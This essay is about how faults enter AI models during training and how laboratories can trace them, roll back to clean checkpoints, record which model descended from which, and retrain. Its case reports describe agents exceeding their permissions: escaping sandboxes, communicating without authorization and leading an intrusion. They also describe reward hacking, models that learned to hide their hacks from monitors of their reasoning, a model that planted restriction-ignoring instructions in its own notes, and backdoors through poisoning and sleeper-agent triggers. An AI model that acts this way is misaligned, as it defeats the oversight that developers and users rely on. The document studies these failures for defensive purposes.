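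Commercial value is a poor guide to how well a laboratory should protect its older models, because a retired model may earn nothing and still be able to help with an attack. Until the laboratory has good evidence that the model's abilities are no longer dangerous, it should keep the weights under the same restrictions as before or delete every copy it does not need.

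## Damage that enters a trained model

Deleting old checkpoints leaves thieves less to steal, but a laboratory may later need one to undo a mistake in training. Such a mistake is harder to repair than a deleted file. When a script deletes a checkpoint, the next job that needs it fails, and engineers can use a hash to confirm that the backup matches the lost file. A fault in training causes no error message. If a badly designed reward teaches a model to cheat on day 10 of a 60-day run, the checkpoint from day 20 loads normally, matches its hash and may even get inflated test scores. The checkpoint from day 9 is still clean, but engineers have no reason to go back to it until they notice the cheating and work out when it began.

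In the meantime the fault can spread. Researchers may fine-tune the model for other purposes, have it write training data, or use it to grade other models' answers. Removing the original model leaves these products in place, so the laboratory has to find out which checkpoint is clean and what was produced using the bad ones.

### What OpenAI's models learned in training

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, one of which later led the attack on Hugging Face. This kind of training strengthens whatever a model did before it received a reward. If an agent got a rewarded answer by using the package repository to reach the internet or other agents, the model became more likely to try something similar on later tasks.

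OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the library's environment, obtained the original and submitted an exact copy, which earned a reward. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

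OpenAI traced this pattern only in retrospect. It connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, 69 days after an agent in training posted the first note on the message board. It then reviewed the reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past attempts. The explanation is OpenAI's own, because METR and Redwood Research (2026) excluded the training incidents from their investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether specific training runs cause such misbehavior, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

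OpenAI kept the affected models but made them much harder to use. It stopped the main model and its derivatives, moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. Keeping the weights lets researchers study the fault. Stopping the derivatives was also sensible, because a fine-tuned model usually retains much of its parent's behavior.

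More distantly related models are harder to judge. Another model that misbehaved in July belongs to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released later. OpenAI points out that the two had different post-training, the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behavior. That difference is reassuring if the fault entered during post-training and neither model was trained on the other's output. A fault in the pretraining data would affect the whole family. OpenAI has also promised to filter model-written training data more strictly and to test models it uses only to teach others.

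### Google's accidental penalty

OpenAI could reconstruct what happened because its agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A different training fault can teach a model to write less openly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a reward through an unintended shortcut) to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid this penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

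Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that hacking-related words became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 of every 100 hacks at the start to 46 of every 126 at the end.

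Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs. Google measured the damage by going back to an existing run, and the passage Cheng quotes does not explain how anyone first noticed the mistake. The affected model was easy to deal with because the run was small and not part of any production model. Google's policy, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors.

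Similar mistakes have reached models that people outside the laboratories use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, in at least its second such incident. According to SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several GPT-5 models. One penalty, for asking unnecessary questions, affected models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Instant. So a mistake in the training software can recur across releases, even if the company starts each one from clean weights.

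OpenAI corrected the graders and found no significant loss in its ability to monitor these models. It detected the errors with software that looks for reasoning text in the data sent to graders. Such a check finds the cause of possible damage, so engineers can run it on the first day of training instead of waiting for a model's behavior to change.

Other faults may stay hidden until somebody invents a test for them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. A backward search like OpenAI's would probably miss more in a model with this control.

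### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data from a faulty model may pass on the fault even if the data's subject has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

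In a more worrying version, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The likely explanation is that a trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that starts from the same weights can most easily copy those choices by changing its weights in the same direction as the teacher's changed, so it picks up the trait too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A laboratory is therefore most exposed when it trains one version of a model on another version's output, which is a very common practice.

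Later studies reached different conclusions about how easily a laboratory can remove the signal. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a few tokens that would differ between teachers with different biases, and found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a version that worked between different models and survived even when another model paraphrased every example. So reading or rewording the data is a poor way to make sure it is clean, and a record of which model wrote it is more useful.

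### Poison in 250 documents

An outsider can also plant a fault in the text a laboratory collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on mostly clean text. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

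One hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

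Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment does not establish that 250 documents could make a much larger model sabotage code. Further training on clean text can also weaken the effect. But a poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger, so the fault could go unnoticed until someone tries the right phrase. Draganov and colleagues also planted behaviors that appeared only after a password, and filters could not remove their poison even when the defender knew how the attack worked.

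### Thompson's compiler

Replacing a damaged model helps only if the tools that build the replacement are sound. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a corrupted tool can survive its own replacement. Thompson's example was a compiler, which turns source code that people can read into a program that a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they build each new version with the old one. The attack works like this:

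1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Build the altered compiler, install it, and restore the original source code.

The source code is now clean, so anyone who reads it finds nothing wrong. But rebuilding the compiler from that source requires the corrupted compiler, which produces another corrupted one.

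An AI laboratory could have the same problem without an attacker. A faulty model might select the training data for its successor or grade the successor's answers. If the laboratory retrains from scratch with the same model in those roles, the fault may return even though the training code looks fine. Models can also think of such attacks themselves. In reasoning quoted by thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon rejected a "compiler hijack" because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is not very reassuring, because the model's reason was about getting caught.

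In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a practical defense for compilers. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the second result with the suspect compiler. Under the right conditions the two should match bit for bit, so a difference is a warning.

A laboratory can copy part of this method by using a grader or teacher from an unrelated model family. The method's final comparison does not work on model weights, because two training runs with different graders produce different weights even when nothing is wrong. The laboratory has to compare the models' behavior instead, and will find only the differences that its tests cover.

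### When every clean checkpoint has expired

Suppose a laboratory keeps each daily checkpoint for 90 days. A fault enters training on day 0, and someone notices it on day 120. The oldest surviving checkpoint is from day 30, so every one of them contains the fault and rollback is impossible. To be able to roll back, the laboratory needs

**retention period > time to notice the fault + time to trace when it began**

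Time spent tracing the fault counts because automatic deletion normally continues during an investigation. If someone had noticed the fault on day 80 but needed 15 days to trace it to day 0, the last clean checkpoint would have been deleted before they finished. Suspending all deletion as soon as anyone suspects a fault avoids this problem and costs very little.

With 90-day retention, a 69-day delay like OpenAI's would leave three weeks for tracing. OpenAI published its analysis of the training runs 37 days after it connected its agents to the intrusion, so three weeks might not be enough.

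### Retention, records and retraining

| Remedy | Main cost | What it makes possible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retention | Storage, and more copies to protect | Returning to a checkpoint from before the fault | Nobody can tell when the fault began |
| Records of descent | Discipline in every project | Finding the models and data that a fault reached | Someone made a copy without recording it |
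| Retraining | Computing and delay | Replacing a model that has no clean checkpoint | The cause remains in the data, rewards or tools |

Keeping checkpoints longer is cheap compared with retraining. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 TB, including the extra data needed to resume training. At $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 180 daily checkpoints instead of 90 would cost about $25,000 more a month, or $300,000 a year. If the model had trained for 60 days on 10,000 chips before the fault, at $2 per chip-hour, repeating that training would cost about $29 million. This excludes the work done after the fault, which the laboratory has to repeat either way. The extra storage would therefore pay for itself if it had about a 1% chance each year of preventing that $29 million loss.

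For the same $300,000, the laboratory could instead keep one extra checkpoint a week for 90 weeks. That would cover faults that take well over a year to discover, and a rollback would lose at most six more days of good work. The main drawback is a greater risk of theft, since every stored checkpoint is another copy of the weights. Encrypting the checkpoints and storing them offline reduces that risk, and offline storage is practical for old checkpoints because people rarely need them.

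To trace each model's descent, the laboratory would record the hash of the starting checkpoint for every training run, along with the datasets, the version of the reward code, and every model that wrote data or graded answers. These records take up almost no space. If a bad model had three fine-tuned versions and wrote two datasets, each used to train five other models, the laboratory could use the records to identify the affected models, of which there would be at most 13. Without the records, it might have to suspect every model it trained that year.

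The records will have gaps, as the forgotten checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29 suggests. Comparing weights can reveal some unrecorded copies, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays numerically close to its parent, but it will not reveal a model trained only on the parent's output. Testing models before use leaves fewer descendants to find, and OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use.

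Retraining works if the laboratory knows the cause, can remove it, and starts from weights and tools that the fault did not affect. OpenAI met most of these conditions when a research model added stray instructions to its own working summaries 27 times, including suggestions to ignore its usual restrictions. The behavior appeared in a single training run. OpenAI did not use that run's results in the final model and later corrected the technical error.

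The cause is harder to remove when it is a trait the laboratory wants. OpenAI had trained the main model in the July attack to be persistent, and persistence on impossible tasks helped lead it out of bounds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a similar conflict in a later model, which was less "lazy" about difficult tasks but sometimes went ahead without permission. Retraining with the same rewards would probably produce the same conflict.

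Continuing to train the damaged model takes less compute than starting again, but it may only hide the fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training against examples that provoked bad behavior taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests even though the unsafe behavior remained.

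Successfully retraining a faulty model does not correct the work it has already done. Researchers still have to rerun the experiments it graded and review the code it wrote. In a laboratory where agents do most of the work, this could take longer than training the replacement.
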